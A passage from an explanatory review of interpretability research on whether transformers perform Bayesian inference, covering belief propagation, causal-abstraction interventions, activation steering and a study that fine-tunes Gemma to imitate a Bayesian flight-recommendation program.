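This has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the earlier inputs as the keys, and their outputs as the values. For a new input of 1 in the example, it gives 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 0.8, the first estimate in the table's last row.

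Akyürek and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent or a single Sherman–Morrison update, according to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026). The Sherman–Morrison formula revises an inverse matrix after one new example, so here it corresponds to a step of sequential Bayesian updating. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also credits Akyürek and colleagues with showing that transformers can learn the ridge estimator from examples in the prompt.

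Constructions like these show what a transformer can express, but it is harder to determine what training produces. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers also corrected for the curvature of the error, which made them better than plain gradient descent. Such corrections make gradient descent harder to distinguish from the ridge formula. In the example, a step size of 1/6 reaches 1.333 in one step, but the network would have to compute that 1/6 from the inputs, and the ridge formula uses the same inverse.

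*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Its trained transformers fitted the least-squares line partly through some mechanism that the proposed construction didn't include, and one run may have handled a division differently than the construction predicted.

### What extra layers are for

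In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) connect the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts by asking what a network gains from several layers. They limited how many numbers a network could collect from the examples in its prompt. A one-layer network had to collect them all at once, while a deep one collected one per layer, so what it collected next could depend on the earlier numbers.

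With a Gaussian prior, a deep network has no advantage over a one-layer network. The posterior's spread depends on which quantities the network measures, not on their values, so all the measurements can be fixed in advance. Trained one-layer and many-layer networks reached about the same error, as the theory predicts.

Raj and Reddy then built a prior from a tree with eight levels of branching. Each of its 256 possible coefficient vectors corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf. Only the coordinates on that path are non-zero, and the sign of each gives the next turn. The best coordinate to measure next therefore depends on the turns so far. At the noise level they used, one good fixed set of measurements could resolve about three levels of the tree, while a procedure that followed the path could resolve about six.

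On this prior, the deep network beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute, but it did not match the path-following procedure. They tested the explanation by patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with values from another run. They recorded the keys that determined what the network measured for one path, then used them while the network processed a different path. The error rose sharply when the two paths separated early and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the paths were similar or the replacement began in a late layer.

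This is good evidence that intermediate results guide later steps. Each layer pools information from all the examples and further narrows the remaining hypotheses, whereas sequential updating would take the examples in order. The main network's simplified design kept its summary of the examples separate from the examples themselves, but Raj and Reddy also found the patching effect in a conventional linear-attention transformer.

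### Different mechanisms for neighbouring predictions

One network can also use different mechanisms for the same task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on interleaved segments of several time series. In each series, an unknown matrix turned each state into the next. A label marked which series each segment came from. When a series resumed after an interruption, the network had to predict its next state.

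Only the label identifies the series until its first new state appears, after which the state is usually enough to identify it. When the researchers swapped in the label of another series, the error on the first prediction rose sharply, but the later predictions hardly changed. The network seemed to identify the series from the latest state and the earlier context, which the researchers call a "Bayesian-style" prediction.

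They then arranged two series to reach the same state when one resumed, so only the label indicated the next state. The error on the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1. Ignoring the label and averaging the two possible continuations would have given an average error of about 0.5, while a full Bayesian would have used the label and made almost no error.

So the network had the relevant evidence and could use it for one prediction, but didn't use it for the next. Daniels and colleagues also removed the connections that each prediction didn't need, and found that the circuits for the first and second predictions were completely distinct. Evidence that a network uses a Bayesian procedure for one token therefore doesn't establish that it does so for the next.

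### Belief propagation across layers

The closest evidence for an ordered Bayesian calculation comes from data with a hidden tree structure. A symbol at the top produces symbols below it, each of those produces more, and the network sees only the bottom row. Belief propagation is exact on such a tree. It passes evidence upwards to work out the hidden symbols, then passes the results down to the missing symbol. The upward message to a hidden symbol *b* is

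$$u_b = \sum_{\mathbf a} \psi(b, \mathbf a) \prod_j u_{a_j}$$

where *ψ* is 1 if *b* can produce the set of children **a** and 0 otherwise, and each *u* on the right is the message from one child. Suppose X can produce *ab* or *ba*, Y can produce *aa* or *bb*, and all these rules are equally common. If the left child is certainly *a* and the right child is *b* with probability 0.8, the messages are 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. Each message is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence below a symbol given that symbol, so this calculation follows Bayes' rule closely.

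Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, trained four-layer transformers to fill in a missing symbol in rows of 16. The models' predictions came close to the exact probabilities, and were still strongly correlated with them on random rows very unlike the training data. Early layers attended to neighbouring symbols and later layers to larger blocks, as if the models were working up the tree of hidden symbols behind each row. Probes could identify low-level hidden symbols from early layers, but higher-level ones only from later layers.

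Passing messages up and then down a four-level tree ordinarily takes eight steps. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that four layers are enough if the network computes both passes in parallel and stores more intermediate values. They caution that this construction is not an exact explanation of what their trained networks do.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, compared trained layers with the messages that belief propagation computes. They wanted to explain why translations of the same sentence have similar representations in the middle layers of multilingual models. They made artificial languages that share the upper levels of a tree but differ in the lower ones, and worked out the seven steps that belief propagation needs to predict the next token. They then built a theoretical network in which each layer holds the results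 of one more step, and fitted linear maps to it from a trained eight-layer transformer.

The trained layers predicted the theoretical layers in roughly the expected order. The pattern of errors also resembled the one the researchers got when they predicted the theoretical network's layers from each other. This comparison could have failed because the tree came from the data, whereas Coppola's theorem defines the graph from the weights and so applies to any weights.

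But the evidence rests on linear prediction. Recovering a message from a layer with a linear map doesn't show that the network computed it from the previous message, or that later layers use it. The researchers also let each message, once used, fade by half at every step instead of disappearing. This is plausible in a network whose layers add to a shared vector, but they chose it partly because it fit the trained networks better.

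The same study found that training data can change the algorithm. When a sentence in one language could contain pieces of the other, the networks' layers resembled the full upward and downward calculation. With no mixing, they resembled a shortcut that makes the same upward pass but combines the downward pass into one final step. Both methods give the same posterior predictive, so nobody could tell from perfect predictions alone which one a network used. Doshi and colleagues inferred the method mainly from the layer where the two languages looked most alike, which was in the middle for the full calculation and near the end for the shortcut.

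The evidence for ordinary language models is less direct. The theory implies that removing whatever can be predicted linearly from the previous layer should make a layer's representations of a text and its translation more alike. This held across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The result suggests that these models build up abstract information while retaining surface details, but a model could do that without passing Bayesian messages.

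### Do parallel and approximate routes count?

One argument for counting circuits that process observations in parallel as Bayesian is that Bayes' rule relates the prior, likelihood and posterior without fixing the order of the arithmetic. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* shows that, for a fixed hypothesis, the log posterior before the final rescaling is a sum of one term for the prior and one for each observation. A network can therefore add the terms in parallel without losing accuracy, and it would be odd to call only the slower, sequential method Bayesian.

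The Mess3 formula only approximates Bayes' rule, but its sum nearly matches the exact belief when each symbol is weak evidence. For example, if each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the sum after two As is 0.437 and the exact belief is 0.439. Piotrowski and colleagues accordingly call the algorithm a parallel version of "partial Bayesian inference", and statisticians routinely describe approximate methods as Bayesian.

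Someone who calls a model Bayesian only if it carries out the steps of Bayes' rule can reply that the attention head adds corrections to probabilities, whereas the rule multiplies a prior by likelihoods. Adding gives nearly the same result when the evidence is weak, but on RRXOR it loses everything the observer could have learned from earlier bits. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise hold that Bayesian behaviour doesn't guarantee Bayesian steps internally. If any method that ends near the posterior counted as Bayesian, gradient descent on a regression estimate would count, and so would a large enough table of answers.

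Much of this disagreement comes from treating "parallel" and "approximate" as the same property. A recurrent network could compute the Mess3 sum one symbol at a time, multiplying its old correction by 0.55 and adding the new one, and the result would be just as inaccurate as when the sum is computed in parallel. A network could also compute the exact belief in parallel by multiplying the matrices for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairing the results in the same way until one matrix remains, which takes four rounds for ten symbols. Whether an algorithm is sequential or parallel is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject it as Bayesian.

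Approximations also depart from Bayes' rule in different ways. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) approximates the full belief with one computed from only the last few observations, starting from a fixed belief. With a window of two symbols and even starting odds, this method gives state A a probability of 0.735 after three As, compared with 0.827 from the sum and 0.788 from the exact calculation. The window method follows the rule more closely because it multiplies priors by likelihoods correctly, but it ignores earlier observations. The sum uses all the observations and combines them incorrectly, yet its estimate is closer to the exact one in this example.

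Exact parallel updating should count as Bayesian on the demanding reading, because each quantity in Bayes' rule still has a counterpart in the calculation. The Mess3 network qualifies only partly. Its attention layer starts from the right prior and gives each symbol a correction derived from Bayes' rule, but nobody has yet explained the feed-forward step that brings the result close to the exact posterior.

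## Changing a belief inside the model and watching the answers

A probe can show that activations contain a belief, and a circuit analysis can suggest how the network computes it. To find out whether the network uses the belief, researchers change it during a run and check whether the answers change as Bayes' rule requires.

### Matching edits in the network and the algorithm

Suppose a network has learned to predict tosses of the two coins. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.506, and a researcher suspects that a certain part of the activations holds it. The researcher runs the network on heads, heads, where the posterior is 0.719, copies that part of the activations, and pastes it into the run on heads, heads, tails. This corresponds to replacing 0.506 with 0.719 in the algorithm and continuing from there. If the researcher is right, every later answer should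 change to match the edited algorithm's.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the 0.8 coin? | 0.506 | 0.719 |
| Will the next toss be heads? | 0.652 | 0.716 |
| Will the next two both be heads? | 0.447 | 0.530 |
| Is it the 0.8 coin, after one more tail? | 0.291 | 0.506 |

If the edit changes the model's answer about the next toss but not its answer about the coin, it has altered one prediction and not the belief that both answers depend on.

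Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an edit to the network and *ω*(*i*) is the matching edit to the algorithm. The map *τ* translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching edit in the algorithm and running that. When this holds for all the edits under consideration, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

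Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. An activation vector usually holds many things at once, so researchers often replace only the part that lies along a few directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \pi h_{\text{source}} + (I - \pi)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

The matrix *π* picks out those directions, and the rest of the original vector stays unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate matches with the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of edits after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that this score depends only on the algorithm's output after the edit, not on its inner steps.

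The result therefore depends on which variables the algorithm has. The coin-counting table program passes if the algorithm has only a posterior and a prediction, because changing the program's counters from two heads and one tail to two heads and no tails moves its answer from 0.652 to 0.716. It fails if the algorithm also has a variable for the prior, because no part of the program corresponds to the prior.

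### A hidden cause with two effects

Amir Mohammadpour and Michael Franke ran a test of this kind in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Their data come in groups of three symbols, which stand for a cause and its two effects, each either + or −. The cause is + half the time, and each effect independently takes the same value as the cause with probability *p*. The symbols appear in random order, so you can't tell the cause by its position. There are three contexts, each with its own six symbols and its own value of *p*: 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

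When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause from them. If *p* is 0.8, a single + effect makes the log-odds of a + cause log 4, or 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. A second + effect adds another 1.39 and raises the probability to 0.941. If the two effects disagree, the probability is 0.5.

In one context, the researchers never trained the network to infer the cause from both effects. Whenever the cause came last in that context, they left it out of the loss and hid it from attention. The network could still learn to infer the cause from one effect in that context and from both effects in the others. They trained 45 transformers, 15 for each choice of withheld context. Each had two layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 16 numbers and 4,051 parameters.

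On the withheld cases, the networks' KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times their overall average, but still far below that of a random baseline. They were especially good at recognising that the missing symbol was the cause. No table of answers learned in training could have covered these cases, so the networks must have applied something they learned from the other contexts.

### Averaging the evidence, then counting it

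Before the first layer, the vector for each symbol is nearly the sum of a larger part that depends on the symbol's role (the cause or one of the two effects) and a smaller part that depends on whether its value is + or −. The vectors for the + and − versions of an effect are farther apart in contexts with a higher *p*, so the distance between them reflects how informative the effect is.

Only one of the two attention layers matters, and its weights depend on position, not content. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the activations after this layer were almost exactly a sum of one term for each symbol seen. With two symbols, each term was 0.54 to 0.57 times its size when the symbol appeared alone. The layer therefore roughly averages the symbols' vectors, since averaging would give 0.5 and adding would give 1.

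After centring, the vectors for the three roles sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, which identifies the symbol still to come. The parts for + and − also average, so two + effects give the same result as one, while a + and a − cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke call the direction along which this happens the belief coordinate.

| Effects seen | Belief coordinate | Correct log-odds of a + cause, *p* = 0.8 | Correct probability |
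|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 1.39 | 0.800 |
| +, + | 1 | 2.77 | 0.941 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Before the final normalisation, the coordinate gives the direction of the evidence but doesn't distinguish one + effect from two. Normalisation creates that difference by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their spread. The average of two role vectors is shorter than a single one, so the whole vector is shorter, and its spread smaller, after two effects than after one. Dividing by the smaller spread makes the belief coordinate larger. If the role part made up the whole vector, its length would halve and the coordinate would exactly double, as Bayes' rule requires. In the trained networks, normalisation produced most of the increase.

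Multiplying an average by the number of items gives their sum, so the network is indirectly adding up log-odds. But the doubling is exact only with three variables. If there were a cause and three effects, with role vectors of equal length spread evenly, the same step would multiply the coordinate by 1.73 after two matching effects, instead of by the correct 2.

In the withheld context, the networks gave about the right log-odds after one effect but less than double that after two matching effects. The vector had shrunk only 67% as much as in the other contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke traced this to many small misalignments between the parts of the network. For example, if the coordinate grew by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the probability of a + cause would be 0.889 instead of 0.941.

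### One edit, two predictions

A belief about the cause should also affect what the network expects of an effect it hasn't seen yet. According to Bayes' rule, the two predictions are related by

$$\tanh(\Lambda_{\text{effect}}/2) = (2p-1)\,\tanh(\Lambda_{\text{cause}}/2)$$

where Λ stands for log-odds, and tanh(Λ/2) is just twice the probability minus one. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the network has seen one + effect. The probability of a + cause is 0.8 and the probability that the other effect is + is 0.68. An edit that raises the first probability to 0.941 must raise the second to 0.765.

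In what they call a joint dependency intervention, Mohammadpour and Franke added different multiples of a fixed amount along the belief coordinate, just after the relevant attention layer, and measured both predictions. A network could easily have failed this test. For example, if the log-odds of both predictions grew in proportion to the coordinate, doubling it would have raised the second probability to 0.819.

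In the 135 combinations of network and context, the prediction for the other effect followed the formula across the range of edits, most closely where *p* was 0.9. Adding one unit of belief moved the log-odds of the cause slightly less than one real effect should. After two effects, the same unit moved the log-odds further, by about the factor that normalisation introduces. The coordinate therefore measures the average evidence per effect, and its value in log-odds depends on how many effects the network has processed.

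### Whether this counts as Bayesian inference

Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the mechanism implements "genuine Bayesian inference for the task". Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for calling something a representation: it carries information about what it represents, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. The belief coordinate meets all three, because it follows the evidence about the cause, editing it changes the predictions, and an edit can make the network act as if the cause were + when the evidence favours −.

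The coordinate holds only part of the posterior. A researcher who probed it would find the same value after one + effect as after two, and might conclude that the network doesn't use the second. The rest of the posterior is in the length of the vector, which the network doesn't combine with the coordinate until just before the output. This doesn't disqualify the mechanism, because a variable in an algorithm can correspond to several parts of a network together.

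A bigger gap is that these experiments can't show whether the network combines the evidence with a prior. The cause is + half the time in every context, so its prior log-odds are always zero and adding them changes nothing. The study therefore supports the claim that the network accumulates graded evidence, which is only part of what the demanding reading of "Bayesian" requires.

The results on the withheld cases fit two descriptions. Either the network follows Bayes' rule with an error in one context, or it exactly follows a different rule that gives the second effect too little weight there. Geiger and colleagues discuss this kind of choice and suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more even when it fits less exactly. Here the simpler description, Bayes' rule, covers all the contexts, and the incomplete shrinkage accounts for the error.

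### Belief or copying in Llama

Nobody has traced a complete circuit of this kind in a large model, where copying is often the main alternative explanation to a belief. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment in which Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a grid of 16 unrelated words, where only neighbouring words could follow each other. As the walk got longer, the model suddenly became much better at naming a neighbour, and its activations came to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had inferred the grid. Arditi replied that the results could come from induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next.

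Kowalyshyn and colleagues used walks on either the grid or a ring of 16 words, so the model had two hypotheses to choose between. When prompts mixed walks from both graphs equally, the activations showed both layouts, along directions at right angles. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. The model also learned the ring faster, which they interpret as a prior favouring simpler graphs, since the ring has 16 links and the grid has 24. But each link comes up more often in a ring walk than in a grid walk of the same length, so a model that only copied might also learn the ring faster.

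They then took 200 pairs of prompts that ended on the same word, one from each graph, and copied the residual stream at the final position from one run into the other. Copying it after layer 16 moved the model's preference 60% of the way to the other graph, and copying it after layer 30 moved the preference 99% of the way. The 99% figure is unsurprising because the model has only 32 layers and computes its output from that vector.

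The patch also raised the scores of neighbours whose links to the final word had never appeared in the prompt being patched. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple copying. But the patched vector came from a 1,400-token prompt on the other graph, which would normally have included each of those links dozens of times. Induction heads could have copied the links in that run, and the patch would then have carried over the result.

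Their other intervention is more informative. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many prompts and added five times this vector to the activations on new ring prompts. The model's preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a vector computed from shuffled labels. So one direction can shift the model towards one graph whichever word comes last. Part of the effect might come from word frequency, since a walk on the grid visits its central words twice as often as its corners, whereas a walk on the ring visits every word equally often.

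Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that structure inference and copying probably operate together. The interventions are consistent with that account, but they don't test whether the preference shifts as Bayes' rule would prescribe.

### Steering as a change of prior

Adding a vector to a model's activations to influence its behaviour is called activation steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the model's prior, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. If so, the two should add up in log-odds:

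$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{1-P(c \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *c* is a behaviour, such as answering as a narcissist would, *b* is its log-odds before any steering or examples, *m* is the strength of steering and *N* is the number of examples. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the model's answers.

The formula predicts sudden changes in behaviour and where they occur. Suppose *b* is −4, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this number to 4.

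Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so steering wasn't simply making the model say "yes" more often.

The close fit shows that steering and examples combine almost additively, but not that steering changes a prior. Raising the prior probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 1.39 to its log-odds, about as much as three heads do (1.41). The same equation would therefore hold if steering acted like a fixed piece of extra evidence. It would also hold if steering acted on the choice of answer after the model had formed its belief. The formula also departs from Bayes' rule, because each new example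 counts for less than the one before. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence from independent examples of equal strength grows in proportion to *N*.

Bigelow and colleagues report that steering usually works in only one or a few layers, fails when the added vector is too large, and had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini. The formula also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. It is a good description of how two ways of influencing a model combine, but these results don't establish the mechanism.

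### A subspace that carries concepts

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a large model uses a particular internal representation. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the model reads "Earth's natural satellite" and has to answer "moon". Llama-3.1 70B got 75% right with one example in the prompt and 88% with 24. The researchers looked for directions that the model's middle and late layers share, and call the space those directions span a conceptual subspace.

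They then corrupted the prompt and restored only the part of the activations in that subspace. At the best layers, this recovered 91% of the log-probability lost from corrupting the descriptions in the examples, 88% of that lost from corrupting the answers, and 98% of that lost from corrupting the question. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less. At most layers, keeping only the conceptual subspace left performance almost unchanged. Removing it at the most sensitive layers cut the probability of the right word by more than 60%, but the model could still partly do the task, which suggests that it has other ways of doing it.

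Xu and colleagues also took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit another set and added it there. The model's preference shifted towards the intended word, so the subspace has a structure that carries over between prompts. But they did not manipulate a prior or check the probabilities of competing words against a posterior, so the subspace could hold the model's best guess without the likelihood of the alternatives. An ambiguous description would be a better test, because an edit that made one meaning more likely should make the others less likely by calculable amounts. Tsvilodub and colleagues have patched beliefs more directly, in a model that recommends flights.

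### When many explanations fit

Even a perfect score on interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one bit is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1".

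The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect intervention accuracy, including perfect mappings for both. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

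Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
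- the order of steps in the algorithm can fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

In the two-coin example, if the activations still identify every toss, a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the posterior from them, and a researcher may take the result to be the network's belief. When the researcher edits that "belief", the map can convert the edit into whichever activations make the network give the required answer. The Bayesian inference then happens in the map, as it can in an overly flexible probe.

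Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that training can find such maps. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Flexible maps reached 100% intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. So a perfect score under such a map isn't evidence that a network follows the algorithm.

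### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason. Geiger and colleagues note that rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm in a network that judged whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation.

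But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information in a form such maps can read. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that record a symbol's position in the size of a vector, which no linear map can read. In the common-cause transformers, too, the belief coordinate after the attention layer has the same value for one + effect and for two, so no single linear map from that point gives the right log-odds in both cases. A researcher who accepted only linear maps there would reject a mechanism that produces nearly the right answers.

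Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, its accuracy was low. The names in the test need to be new, because flexible maps often succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues compare the perfect map in their proof to extreme overfitting, because it has to be tailored to every input. Reporting where a map works and where it fails also helps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides the inputs into groups and finds that a proposed algorithm matches the network almost perfectly on some of them, which an average over all inputs would hide.

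Méloux and colleagues also consider the more pragmatic reply that several explanations can be acceptable if they all predict and control the network's behaviour. That may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model, but it helps less in deciding whether the model carries out Bayes' rule, because one acceptable explanation might be Bayesian and another not.

The common-cause study holds up fairly well against these objections. Mohammadpour and Franke found the belief coordinate by breaking the activations into simple linear parts, not by searching for edits that would produce Bayesian answers. They also tested it in contexts where they had withheld the relevant training. However, they did not rule out other explanations that fit equally well. Large edits are also risky. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that an edit can push activations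 outside their normal range and switch on pathways that are inactive in ordinary use. Edits that stay within the range real evidence produces are therefore the best guide to what these networks normally do.

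## A four-part test of one fine-tuned model

Most of the evidence so far comes either from tiny networks with a known posterior or from large models whose beliefs are hard to check against Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a large model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on a task simple enough for exact calculation. To pass their four-part test, the model has to act as a Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs in its answers, and compute its choices from them as Bayesian decision theory prescribes.

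### Recommending flights

The task and the models come from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). An assistant helps a user choose flights over five rounds. In each round, it recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight they wanted. The assistant must infer the user's preferences from these choices.

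Each simulated user has a weight *θ* of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A weight of −1 on price, for example, means a strong preference for cheap flights. With the features of flight *o* scaled from 0 to 1, its value to the user is

$$U(o,\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} o_k\,\theta_k$$

The user always picks the flight with the highest value. The weights can be combined in 625 ways. Qiu and colleagues leave out the user who is indifferent to everything, which leaves 624 hypotheses.

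For comparison, they wrote a program that does exact Bayesian inference, which they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for the users who would have made it and 0 for the others, so each update consists of crossing out users. Suppose three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest. This rules out the 250 users who like high prices and leaves 374, whose average weight on price is −0.50. Because a flight's value is a weighted sum, its expected utility depends only on these averages:

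$$EU(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} o_k\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_k \mid D]$$

The program recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. As in the bijection task, the prior is uniform and every likelihood is 0 or 1.

### Learning from guesses or from answers

Without special training, language models did badly at this. Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, when random guessing would give 33%. The Bayesian program improved from 58% to 81%. People in the assistant's role ended at 47%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the stronger models at the time, at 51%. Asking Gemma to reason step by step did not help, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds.

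Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of Gemma on 6,240 conversations. The Bayes-trained model learned to repeat the program's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds, while the answer-trained model learned to name the flight the user wanted. The table gives final-round accuracy on flights and on two tasks that were not in the training data.

| Task | Untuned | Answer-trained | Bayes-trained | Reference |
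|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian program) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian program) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |

The model learned more from the program's guesses than from users' true choices, although both gave it a Bayesian target. By the theorem on prediction, a model trained on true choices has the lowest loss when it gives each flight its posterior predictive probability. But two users with the same history can want different flights next, and the model has to average over such differences to find the right probabilities. The program has already done this averaging, and it gives the same recommendation whenever the history and the flights are the same. This is probably a considerable advantage with only 6,240 conversations.

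Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from wrong answers keeping the model from memorising its training data, or from the program's correct prior. When they replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, accuracy reached only 45%. Models trained on the recommendations of programs with two mismatched priors still reached 66% and 71%, so the prior matters but accounts for only part of the gain.

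The two targets are also slightly different. Suppose five users remain equally possible and two flights differ only in price. Three users have a weight of −0.5 on price and two have a weight of 1. The user has a 60% chance of choosing the cheaper flight, but the average weight is 0.1, so the program recommends the more expensive one. The program therefore doesn't always maximise its chance of matching the user, although Qiu and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper limit.

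The gains on hotels and shopping suggest that the models learned something more general than flight preferences. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) take this as a sign that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". But the hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, and a model could do fairly well on the shopping task by recommending whatever most resembles the user's earlier choices. In a similar project, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate another Bayesian program on film recommendation, hidden circuits and word guessing. The model learned each task well, but training on two of them hardly helped with the third. Those tasks differ from each other much more than flights and hotels do,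 so the two projects' results are compatible if what transfers is a method for inferring preferences.

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people take the user's role. The untuned models did well from the start because most people want cheap flights, but the models didn't improve over the rounds. The Bayes-trained models improved and outperformed the Bayesian program. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, and a single inconsistent choice makes the program permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The Bayes-trained Gemma was also more robust than the program when simulated users chose against their preferences 10% to 60% of the time. It had evidently not copied exactly the program's all-or-nothing likelihood, which a Bayesian who allowed for mistakes would not use either.

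### Acting like the program

Tsvilodub and colleagues first measured how often each of this study's three versions of Gemma recommended the same flight as the Bayesian program. The Bayes-trained model agreed with it 84% of the time and the answer-trained model 69%, while the untuned model was near chance. Some of this gap is expected because only the Bayes-trained model had been trained to copy the program. But that model also predicts users' true choices better, so it had learned more than the program's peculiarities.

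They then rearranged the first four rounds, which should make no difference to a Bayesian, and found no significant change in agreement. This is a weaker check than the order tests described earlier, because a model could change many individual answers and still be right equally often. Making one of the user's choices random had no significant effect either, but making three random lowered agreement for both trained models.

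To compare probabilities as well as choices, the researchers converted the program's expected utilities into a policy:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta\,EU(o')}}$$

A higher *β* makes the policy more decisive. For expected utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23 when *β* is 1, and 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06 when *β* is 4. With *β* at 1, the program gave its top flight an average probability of 0.46, while the Bayes-trained model gave its own top flight 0.74 and the answer-trained model gave its own 0.72. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the models may be less sensitive to uncertainty. However, the program that produced the training data always named the single best flight, so log loss rewarded the Bayes-trained model for putting as much probability as possible on one option.

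With *β* set to 4, the value that fitted both models best, the Bayes-trained model's probabilities were closer to the program's than the answer-trained model's were. The KL divergence was 0.10 when the Bayes-trained model agreed with the program and 0.38 when it didn't, compared with 0.26 and 0.90 for the answer-trained model.

The two models also failed differently, with the Bayes-trained model's errors tending to be close calls. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-trained model. The comparison is not quite fair to the answer-trained model, because its ideal output is the probability that the user will choose each flight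 rather than a policy based on expected utility.

### Beliefs in the middle layers

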